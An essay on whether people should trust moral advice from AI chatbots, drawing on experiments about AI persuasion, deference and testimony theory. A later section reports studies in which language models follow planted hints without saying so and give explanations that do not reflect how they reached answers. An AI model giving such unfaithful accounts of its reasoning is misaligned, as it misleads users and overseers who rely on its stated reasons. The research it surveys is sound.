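In book 12 of his *Institutio Oratoria*, the Roman teacher Quintilian claims that only a good man can be a true orator. One of his arguments is that a bad man's words clash with his thoughts, and that this insincerity always shows. If he were right, the woman could treat a persuasive speech as a sign of good character. But when Quintilian imagines a bad man who speaks superbly, he just refuses to call him an orator, which doesn't help anyone in the audience. He also allows a good man to mislead a judge for a good purpose. And if the program has no convictions, its words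 can't contradict them, so there is no insincerity to notice.

### Convinced, deferring or manipulated

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) separates two ways advice can change a belief. One is deference, as when most of us believe there are more than four phases of matter because a physicist says so. The other is seeing for ourselves that the advice is right. If a friend points out that an expensive mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat five-mile commute, we can see that she is right even if she knows nothing about bikes. The two often mix. The woman might be half convinced by the line about everyone pretending, and half inclined to believe it because her friend is usually sensible.

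She could also change her mind because somebody manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but roughly, it is influencing people in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. If the acquaintance tells her at ten to eight that she must decide before visiting hours end, when she could decide tomorrow, he is exploiting her tiredness. He could also manipulate her without lying, by choosing the true statement that frightens her most.

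If manipulation requires an intention, a book can't manipulate its readers, and perhaps a program can't either. That matters for blame, but it doesn't make the resulting beliefs any better supported. Manipulation is also hard to tell apart from rational persuasion in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which factual detail did more than personal tailoring to make models persuasive, though one study it covers found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile worked better. Someone who changes her mind after reading a lot of facts will naturally think she has responded to reasons.

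### What being persuaded is worth

Suppose an adviser argues for 200 claims, of which 100 are true and 100 are false, and the woman can't tell in advance which are which. It persuades her of 90 of the true ones and 80 of the false ones. Of the 170 claims she now believes, 90 are true, so being persuaded of a claim should raise her confidence in it from 50% to only about 53%. If the adviser had persuaded her of only 30 of the false claims, 90 of her 120 new beliefs would be true, and her confidence should rise to 75%.

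In general, if she starts with confidence p, and the adviser would persuade her of a true claim with probability t and of a false one with probability f, then her confidence after being persuaded should be

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The table assumes that she starts at 50%.

| Persuades her of true claims | Persuades her of false claims | Her confidence if persuaded | Her confidence if not persuaded |
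|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

How much reason being persuaded gives a listener to believe a claim depends only on the ratio of t, the share of true claims the adviser convinces her of, to f, the share of false ones. A clumsy adviser who convinces her of 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones gives her as much reason to believe as a fluent one with rates of 90% and 30%. An adviser who can argue equally well for either side gives her none. If an adviser who can convince her of almost anything fails to convince her of a particular claim, she learns more from the failure than she would have from a success.

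This explains what was good about Gorgias's visits to the sick. Suppose an adviser picks the true side nine times out of ten before it starts to argue, and then persuades 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. The woman should be 90% confident as soon as she hears which side it has taken, and 91% confident once it has persuaded her, so nearly all of her confidence comes from the choice of side. Quintilian's good man might deserve belief for the same reason, if he also knows his subject.

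The calculation treats the fact that she was persuaded as her only evidence, but she has more if she can also examine the argument. Nobody can measure t and f for moral claims without first settling which claims are true, but experimenters can test whether the same adviser persuades people equally well of opposite claims.

### Trolley advice that pointed both ways

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed its answers to people in the United States and asked each to judge one of two cases: diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. The advice shifted judgements in both cases, and in the bridge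 case it reversed the majority view. It had almost as much influence when participants knew that a chatbot had written it as when they thought it came from a "moral advisor".

Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Yet the judgements they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. The experiment probably overstates the advice's effect. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, and people who forget advice are presumably less affected by it.

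The same researchers then tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what moved people. *Justification optional* (2026) returned to the bridge case with 1,269 participants and removed the argument from some of ChatGPT's answers, leaving only the recommendation. The arguments made no detectable difference. An earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports that among people who read the advice with its argument, 70% endorsed pushing when ChatGPT recommended it and 27% did when ChatGPT recommended against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%.

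When ChatGPT gave arguments for its advice, 70% of people agreed with the advice to push, and 73% agreed with the advice not to. If one of these answers is right, at least 70% of those who were given the wrong advice agreed with it. Some of them would have agreed anyway, but we can't tell how many because no group judged the case without advice. Still, the mere fact that people ended up agreeing with ChatGPT gave them hardly any reason to be more confident than before.

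Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant, welcome any way out, and then tell themselves that the advice was plausible. Their evidence is that people who followed the advice rated the same text as more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it, although they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. But this comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. Perhaps people follow a source with little authority only when they already find the text convincing.

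### Everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4o, and more ordinary problems than whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The altruistic advice was that keeping the promise builds trust, which is worth more than money. The egoistic advice was that the extra $100 could pay for education, and that the uncle would probably see the online sale as a smart financial move.

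In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice on six such dilemmas and marked their own judgement on a 100-point scale from egoistic to altruistic. Some read that ChatGPT had written the advice, and others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Egoistic advice led to judgements about 13 points more egoistic than altruistic advice did, and the label made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, at 58 out of 100 against 51. The study was fairly small, and its results are consistent with the label changing the effect of the advice by roughly ten points in either direction, which is almost as large as the effect itself.

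In the second study, 490 people judged a dilemma and then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38. Everyone then saw some of the well-written advice from the first study, presented as AdviceAI's, and judged the original dilemma again. Their judgements shifted toward the advice, and AdviceAI's earlier performance had no detected effect on the size of the shift.

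This might be good news. A source's earlier nonsense doesn't make its current argument any worse, so people who were weighing the reasons should have ignored AdviceAI's record. A third study, with 663 people, tested whether people were weighing the reasons. AdviceAI was always helpful and always recommended the egoistic option, but it gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The absurd advice warned that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and cited the predictions of mythical squirrels.

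The recommendation without reasons, padded with a neutral summary of the dilemma, moved judgements about 7 points towards egoism. The good reasons did not reliably move them further. The absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, which the researchers hadn't predicted before collecting the data. The researchers conclude that people defer to advice case by case, as long as it "seems good enough".

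The conclusion fits the results, but there is another way to read them. The summary in the bare recommendation mentioned both prices, so participants could see without being told that $300 is more than $200. If they could supply the main reason themselves, hearing it from AdviceAI would add little. The other "good" reasons were not very good either, and people were perhaps right not to be moved by a guess about the uncle's admiration for sharp dealing. The friend's remark about everyone at the bedside having to pretend is different because the woman may not have thought of it, and the study tells us little about reasons like that. The average shifts also suggest that good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. The difference could be chance, or a real effect too small for the study to confirm.

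The participants' own reports are harder to explain away. Those who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say that the reasons had made them rethink, yet their answers didn't move reliably further. Krügel and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what people reported and how they answered, as most of their participants denied that advice had affected them. The woman may sincerely believe that the argument convinced her when it was mainly the recommendation that changed her mind.

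All three studies used short exchanges, British participants and small conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. We can't tell from them how people respond to advice about a dying parent, or whether the changes lasted.

Other researchers have also found that the adviser's identity matters little. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. It didn't influence every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both advisers more, whatever they thought of AI. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that human and AI advice had comparable effects on judgements about nine sacrificial dilemmas. Advice to respect a moral prohibition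 influenced participants, but advice to produce the best outcome had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the bridge experiments, in which most people who read the advice to push endorsed pushing.

### Distrust as a safeguard

People are suspicious of machines that give moral advice, and one might hope this would protect them. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants were especially averse to advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice, such as harming one person to benefit several. They expected machines to reason this way, and even when they agreed with a machine's decision, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

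This suspicion is a poor safeguard, for two reasons. First, people in the laptop study rated the AI as less reliable and followed it anyway. Second, people may distrust utilitarians for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Myers and Everett discuss one explanation, that people prefer friends and partners who stick to duties because such people seem more committed and predictable. That is a sensible way to choose a friend, but if utilitarians are right about some question, the same preference will lead people away from the advisers who have the correct answer.

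### Machines against expert persuaders

The moral experiments used old models and a few sentences of advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in live written conversations, mostly about UK policy issues rather than personal dilemmas. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the study compared the models with members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions.

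The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, they shifted people's agreement by roughly 8 points out of 100, and the models shifted it by nearly 5 points more. Coaching with the models that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

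The models' advantage seems to come largely from volume. They replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable factual claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A correlation across 13 averages can't show that the claims caused the persuasion, but the experiment with slower, shorter messages also suggests they did.

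Listeners were bad at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. So t and f in the earlier calculation look uncomfortably close, at least for individual claims of fact.

The models' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). This fits Socrates' view that rhetoric works best on people who don't know the subject. But 5.4 points is still a clear lead, so some knowledge of the subject gave only modest protection. The results are harder to square with Quintilian's view that only a good man can be a great orator. Unless these models are good, great persuasive skill doesn't require goodness.

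The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is somewhat reassuring for opinions on policy, but the woman has to decide tonight, and she can't take the decision back once she has told her father.

### Whether checking the argument is enough

An obvious reply is that if the woman has checked an argument and found it sound, she doesn't need to trust whoever gave it to her. The earlier calculation applies to someone who knows only that she was persuaded, but this woman can examine the premises herself. Landes and colleagues accept this point and quote the satirical headline "Heartbreaking: The Worst Person You Know Just Made A Great Point".

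The reply is right about proofs. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, nothing the author left out can make the conclusion false. But the friend's argument isn't a proof. It assumes that nothing outweighs the reasons it gives, and the woman can't check that by reading them more carefully.

Suppose there are ten considerations of equal weight, five for telling him and five against, and the program prints the five in favour. She checks each one, finds it true and relevant, and ends up far too confident that she should tell him. She should ask whether the program could have printed five equally good considerations for telling him even if she ought to keep silent. The laptop study shows how easily that can happen, since the same model wrote a fluent case for each side and no participant saw both for the same dilemma.

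Krügel and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot for alternative arguments, which helps. If the woman asks for the best case for silence and finds it weak, the original argument deserves more weight. She can't be sure, though, that the program has argued both sides equally well, and it may have slanted its arguments toward the answer she seems to want. It would be better to ask in a new conversation without revealing her view, and better still to ask her aunt, who will make the case for silence as strongly as she can.

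She can also make mistakes when she checks. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* notes that people don't always recognise good advice. Suppose she accepts 95% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, and half of the arguments she meets are sound. An argument that passes her check then has an 83% chance of being sound. Now suppose someone has tested arguments on thousands of people like her and kept the ones they accepted. The unsound arguments that remain are the ones such people find hard to fault, and she might accept 60% of them. If half of the arguments are still sound, one that passes her check has only a 61% chance of being sound, even though her judgement hasn't changed.

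This gets worse as she meets more arguments. If she accepts one unsound argument in five and meets ten unsound ones, there is an 89% chance that she accepts at least one, assuming her mistakes are independent. The models made about 37 checkable claims in each policy conversation, and nobody can verify that many during a 14-minute chat. The reply therefore applies only to someone who has really checked, which takes longer than reading and agreeing. Checking may mean ringing the ward to ask how long her father has, or trying to explain the argument to her aunt in her own words.

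The old book has an advantage here because its author never met the woman and couldn't choose arguments for their effect on her, although a book may have survived because readers liked what it says. The acquaintance has had forty years to learn which phrases persuade decent people. The friend is probably the most dangerous persuader of the four, since she knows exactly what the woman feels guilty about and could talk her into either choice. The woman trusts her friend not to exploit this, and checking the friend's argument won't show whether that trust is justified.

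## Whether the verdict of a non-agent can be trusted

The woman has no time left to check anybody's premises, so she has only the verdict, "tell him". She can still treat its coming from a particular adviser as a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, and people learn a great deal this way, including their own date of birth. Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable, and on one leading account a program can't give testimony at all.

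### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend the assurance view, on which a speaker who tells someone something gives her word rather than just providing evidence to interpret. She invites the listener to rely on her word and becomes answerable if what she said turns out to be false. Unlike a program, which cannot give its word, the friend takes some responsibility for her advice when she says "you should tell him", and the woman can hold it against her if she was careless.

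Jennifer Lackey judges speakers by whether their statements are reliable. In her best-known example, a teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but believes she ought to teach what the evidence supports. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species, and they come to know it from her, although she doesn't believe it. The acquaintance at the hospital could be a moral version of this teacher, passing on true verdicts that mean nothing to him.

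Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, notes that Lackey reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions and motives, although her definition might seem to admit machines as well. It covers communication that a listener can reasonably take as conveying information. Freiman finds similar restrictions in most theories, which require that a testifier intend to testify, that others be able to assess it as rational and responsible, and that it be the sort of thing one can trust. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but adds that a passenger who learns the voice is automated has no less reason to believe it. So the woman can accept that the program doesn't testify and still wonder whether to believe its verdict.

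Defenders of the assurance view can fairly answer that she loses somebody to hold to account. That loss may also affect reliability, since people who will have to answer for a mistake, like the friend who will be at the funeral, have a reason to be careful.

One alternative is to treat the program's output as an instrument reading, like a barometer's. Freiman rejects this because a chatbot produces sentences rather than signs for people to interpret. Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", for statements that an AI generates and delivers without another person's direct involvement, and that the listener experiences much as she would a person telling her something. On this view, the people and organisations behind the system are responsible for the truth of these statements. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that new categories do little to answer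 the practical questions, such as whether a machine's opinion should replace the user's own or count as one consideration among many. Where the resemblance is relevant, Bell would reason about the machine as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one.

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, whereas we check a thermometer's calibration and never its honesty. But arguing with a program helps mainly because it may print a reason that the woman can judge for herself. If it prints only "tell him", it seems right to ask about its calibration, meaning how often verdicts like this one are right.

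### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. If the friend gave the woman bad advice because she wanted the family to quarrel, that would be a betrayal, but the same advice from the program would be a failure like that of a car's brakes. On Baier's view, the woman can't, strictly speaking, trust the program or the book, though she could trust the people who made them. Freiman agrees but admits that it is hard to say who is responsible for any one sentence of a program's output, because so many people help to produce it.

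Reliance is sometimes better than trust. The ward's staff rely on a heart monitor and would be foolish to prefer a devoted nephew's guess at the patient's pulse. But trust in a friend covers situations that nobody has tested. If the friend later realises that she was wrong, she will ring the ward. The program won't reconsider unless somebody asks it again, and the acquaintance may realise his mistake but not ring.

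### The credentials problem

A person can check a barometer against the weather, but moral verdicts are hard to check independently. People who need a moral adviser seem to know too little to recognise a good one, which philosophers call the credentials problem. Some of them add that a real moral expert must be moved by her own advice, which would rule out the acquaintance. That wouldn't help the woman choose, because she would still have to tell whether the adviser's motives were good.

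In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argues that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer. Yet it does seem odder. In earlier work that Sherman examines in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014), McGrath allows that moral experts may exist but denies that we can identify them. We have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", and philosophers who have studied moral questions thoroughly still disagree. Richter's *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) makes a similar point about machines. Engineers can test a system that detects cancer, but nobody has an agreed set of right answers for testing a moral adviser.

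Sherman shows that giving every person's opinion equal weight would have strange results, even if nobody has better credentials than anyone else. Sherman tentatively thinks that there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans disagree. Giving equal weight to everyone in the poll would turn Sherman's tentative opinion into a confident belief in the opposite. There is also no obvious reason to count only Americans, or only the living, and a count that included past centuries might favour slavery.

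McGrath accepts that we can sometimes detect error without an agreed moral standard. Abolitionists had good reason to think that money had distorted their opponents' judgement, because financial interests distort judgement on many other subjects. We can also discount a moral view that depends on false beliefs about race. McGrath then asks whether either side of any current controversy depends so clearly on bias, bad arguments or false information. Sherman tentatively argues that opposition to same-sex marriage and to women's equality does. Even if that argument fails, McGrath's concession matters, because the woman only needs some evidence about which of two opinions is more likely to be mistaken, and she can have that without certifying an expert.

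### What she can check

The credentials problem hardly arises when she already accepts the moral standard and lacks something else, such as facts or impartiality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives two examples. In one, John wants to donate to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, and asks a friend who works in the sector which it is. In the other, he worries that his irritation with a disruptive student will make him mark a paper too harshly, so he asks a colleague to suggest a grade. He relies on the colleague's judgement only because he knows his own is compromised. The woman is exhausted and feels guilty about her brother, so she too has some reason to rely on a calmer adviser.

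She can also test the adviser on easy cases. If it approves of hiding the news to get the inheritance, she can ignore everything else it says. She learns much less if it passes. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 picked the more moral of two actions in short stories 98.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 49.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about chance. But when the same models had to rate social situations on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", all three scored between 50% and 57%. A five-point scale leaves more room for error, and confusing "good" with "very good" is hardly a moral failure, but GPT-5's large lead on the first test nearly vanished on the second.

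Inconsistency is a reason to distrust an adviser, since contradictory verdicts on the same case can't both be right. Consistency is weaker evidence, because an adviser can be consistently wrong. Sherman discusses the claim that many defenders of slavery held logically consistent views. Good replies to objections are better evidence than consistency, if the adviser also concedes sound objections.

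Agreement among independent advisers looks like the most promising check, because it seems to require no moral standard at all. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that advisers make their mistakes independently. Two advisers who are right with probabilities p and q will then agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With three advisers, she can observe three rates of agreement and use them to work out the three accuracies. If the friend and the aunt agree on 62% of questions, the friend and the program on 74%, and the aunt and the program on 66%, then the friend is right 80% of the time, the aunt 70% and the program 90%.

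The three would agree at exactly the same rates if they were instead right 20%, 30% and 10% of the time. To rule this out, the woman has to assume that at least one of them is better than chance. That assumption is modest, but it is still a moral one, so the calculation isn't the independent check McGrath was looking for.

Independence is also hard to find. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time and all say "tell him", the chance that they are right is nearly 99%, assuming that neither answer was more likely to begin with. If she opens the same program in five windows and the copies always answer alike, the chance is still 70%. Programs from different companies are better than copies but may not be independent either. The 13 models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* came from several companies, yet 86% of their answers fell in the top two of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's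 six stages of moral development, which are marked by appeals to abstract principle, compared with about 20% for people. This evidence is limited, because other models assigned the stages and models that give similar justifications needn't make the same mistakes, but it would be rash to treat the 13 models as independent.

Old books have the same problem. Sherman notes that the surviving views on slavery probably came from powerful people, who were also the most likely to benefit from it. Fifty old books defending slavery might therefore count as the testimony of only one interested group.

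### When she and the adviser disagree

Suppose the woman somehow knows that she answers 70% of moral questions with two possible answers correctly, and that the program answers 85% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the program is right and she is wrong on 255 (0.85 × 0.30 × 1,000), and she is right and the program is wrong on 105. So they disagree on 360 questions, and the program is right on about 71% of those. If she knows nothing else about a question on which they disagree, she should expect the program to be right.

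But she decides most things without help and consults it only about the hard questions, not about 1,000 random ones. Suppose she is right on 65% of the hard ones and the program on 55%. The program might do worse because these questions depend on details of her family that she never typed in.

| | She is right | The program is right | They disagree | When they disagree, the program is right | When they agree, both are right |
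|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 70% | 85% | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| The hard ones she asks about | 65% | 55% | 49% | 40% | 69% |

On the hard questions she should usually stick to her own view. Both rows can be true of the same two advisers. If one question in ten is hard, the program must get about 88% of the others right to average 85%. So she can't tell whom to believe tonight from a published accuracy figure, even a correct one. A person's general record has the same limitation, since the friend may be sensible about nearly everything except decisions about a dying father.

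In general, if she is right with probability y and the adviser with probability a, the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree is

a(1 − y) / (a(1 − y) + y(1 − a)).

This is above one half whenever a is greater than y, so she only needs to know which of them is better at questions of this kind. That is easier than measuring the accuracy of either one, though the credentials problem still applies to the comparison.

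If the program tends to make the same mistakes as she does, its verdict deserves more weight when it disagrees with her, and less when it agrees, than it would if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on the same 10% of questions, rather than the 4.5% that independence would predict, the program is right in 80% of their disagreements, because she shares most of its mistakes and those don't produce disagreements. But when the two agree, they are right only 87% of the time, down from 93%. The program's agreement deserves even less weight if it also tends to side with its user.

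The assumption that there are only two answers also matters. She could tell her father tonight, wait until the chaplain comes in the morning, or tell him only if he asks again. With three options, her answer and the program's may differ and both be wrong, so a reason to doubt hers is no longer automatically a reason to accept the program's.

### Values the adviser doesn't state

Two advisers can give the same verdict based on different values. The friend may think the father has a right to know, however much it hurts. The program's verdict may rest on a comparison between one terrible night and several days of confusion that slightly favoured the night. The woman can't know from the advice "tell him" which values produced it. If she agrees with the friend about rights, the program's verdict matches her values only by coincidence, and its next verdict may not match them.

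Richter warns that such assumptions usually stay hidden from users and possibly from developers, and cites Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who found that more recent versions of ChatGPT give mostly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. Programs that follow explicit rules have the same problem. Richter describes one whose designers decided in advance that a duty would override a calculation of consequences. The program applies that ranking every time, but a user who sees only the recommendation can't tell that anyone chose it.

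Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose an artificial adviser that works from the user's own values. This would make the credentials problem much easier, since the woman would only have to judge whether the program applies her standards better than she does when she is tired. It resembles asking a colleague to suggest the grade. Richter objects that it would mainly affirm what its user already prefers, whereas good friends and teachers push back. The objection seems right about mistaken values, which the adviser would not challenge. It is less convincing about lapses, because reminding someone who believes in honesty of her own principles could help stop her from lying out of embarrassment.

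Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues for a much more demanding requirement, that anyone who gives non-experts expert moral counsel must know moral theory. An adviser with a theory could at least state it, making its assumptions clear. But the woman would then have to judge the theory, which is no easier than judging the advice. The friend has no theory to state, but the woman has known her for years and can probably guess what she would say about the next case.

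### Reasons that didn't produce the verdict

An adviser who explains a verdict gives the woman evidence about how it arose. If sensible reasons led the friend to "tell him", her verdict came from a sensible process and deserves some trust, even where the woman can't follow every step. But if the friend reached her verdict in some other way and found the reasons afterwards, they don't show that the process was sensible, even if they make a good argument.

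Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful if the question affects the answer only through these steps. When the reasoning is faithful, the steps are enough to determine the answer, they include everything in the question that bears on it, and changing them changes the answer.

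In one common test, researchers add a hint to the prompt that points to a particular answer, then check whether the model follows it and admits to doing so. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers cut short, reworded or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models to see whether the answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that, even without planted hints, the reasoning of 15 leading models often looked like a defence of an answer towards which the model was already biased. Sometimes a model changed its facts between versions of a question. Unreliable recall could explain some of this, but it is less likely to explain all of it because the biases were systematic.

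However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work suggesting that written steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer. *Lie to Me* mentions an earlier finding that models trained to reason step by step were substantially more faithful than others, although that finding came from only one kind of hint on one general-knowledge test. This evidence is reassuring about long calculations but less so about the woman's question, because a model can presumably write "tell him" without working anything out, so its verdict need not depend on the steps.

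Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help anyone predict what a model will do next. A second model saw a question, the first model's answer, and a slightly different question, and guessed how the first model would answer that one. It guessed once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

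(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the guesser's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has added 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, so models seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack.

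However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five of the models doing the guessing. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although its stated principle implied that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. Only one of the study's seven sets of questions was about ethics, and most of the others involved medical or commercial predictions, so the encouraging averages may not carry over to moral advice.

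Whether a model gives its reasons before or after its verdict may matter. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared reasons that models gave before choosing whom to save with reasons they gave afterwards. The earlier reasons correlated more strongly with how readily a model saved the larger group. The correlations are across models and, as stated in the paper, don't establish that the reasons caused the choices, but they give the woman some grounds to ask for the considerations first and the verdict last. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also found that most models' choices broadly matched their stated reasons. The gap between choices and reasons was largest in some mid-sized models and smallest in two large ones trained for reasoning.

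None of these tests shows the process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results, so nobody yet has a settled way to certify an explanation as faithful. Users may trust explanations anyway. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning steps encourage people to credit a model with understanding and defer to it. If so, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none, since it raises the woman's confidence without making the verdict more reliable.

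People also find reasons for their judgements after making them. Richter quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, who suggest that even Kantian moral philosophy rests on emotional responses that philosophers later rationalise. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of the answers people had just given to a questionnaire about moral issues. Many participants didn't notice, and argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

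So the friend's three reasons may not be what moved her. Perhaps her own parents once hid a death from her, and she has been against it ever since. If the woman knows this, she can allow for it. She can also ask, "If my father stopped asking about my brother, would you still tell him?", but the friend will remember what she has just said and may try to be consistent with it. With the program, the woman can open a new conversation, leave out the father's questions, and see whether the verdict changes.

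## Whether it is wrong to defer on moral questions

Suppose the program has a better record than the woman on questions like hers, and she knows it. The program prints "tell him". She can't see why she should, but she believes it and tells her father. Some philosophers think there is something wrong with her deferring like this, even if telling him is right. Others think she did what she should have done.

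Many people find it odd for a man to give up meat just because a friend tells him that eating it is wrong, when he has no idea why it is wrong. They don't find it odd for him to take an umbrella because a forecaster says it will rain, even if he knows no meteorology. Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) examines this difference. "Pure" excludes cases in which the friend merely knows more of the ordinary facts, such as whether fish feel pain.

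According to Hills, the puzzle assumes that there is moral knowledge, that one person can pass it on by telling another, and that it is always worth having. Rejecting any of these assumptions would remove the puzzle, but the first two are hard to reject. Someone who thought there was no moral knowledge ought to stop making moral judgements, whereas people who refuse to defer want to make up their own minds. Some moral knowledge may be like knowing how to ride a bicycle, which is hard to learn from a description, but "you should be kind, not patronising" is an ordinary statement that anyone can pass on. Doubts about the adviser's reliability don't explain why deferring seems odd either, since they apply equally to one's own judgement.

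*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of moral deference to how odd it looks, on any subject, to drop one's own view for an epistemic peer's. An epistemic peer is someone about as well placed to judge as oneself. This account fits a lot of advice between friends, but it doesn't explain why anyone would still object when the adviser is known to be better, as the program is here.

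### Acting for the right reasons

Hills rejects the third assumption, that moral knowledge is always worth taking when offered. Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth, because a right action has moral worth only when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change because somebody told him it was right. He means well, but he is responding to what he was told rather than to the reasons for honesty, so Hills thinks his action is right but lacks moral worth. Deferring also doesn't give him moral understanding, which takes practice. The same would be true of the woman if she told her father because the program said she should.

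Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, thinks this confuses how people learn something with why they act on it. Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells it because lying is wrong, which is the right reason. This reply works well for general principles but less well for the woman. She can tell her father because it is right, but not because he would otherwise lose his chance to grieve, since she hasn't seen that this matters.

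The philosopher Julia Markovits argues that acting on someone's word can have moral worth. If a doctor has good evidence that a medicine will help, her patient has good reason to take it on her word. Hills answers that the doctor responds to the evidence about the medicine while the patient responds only to the doctor, and that Markovits may be unable to account for this difference. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that acting on someone's word has no moral worth. A mother who gives her son a foul-tasting medicine on the doctor's word is still acting for his sake.

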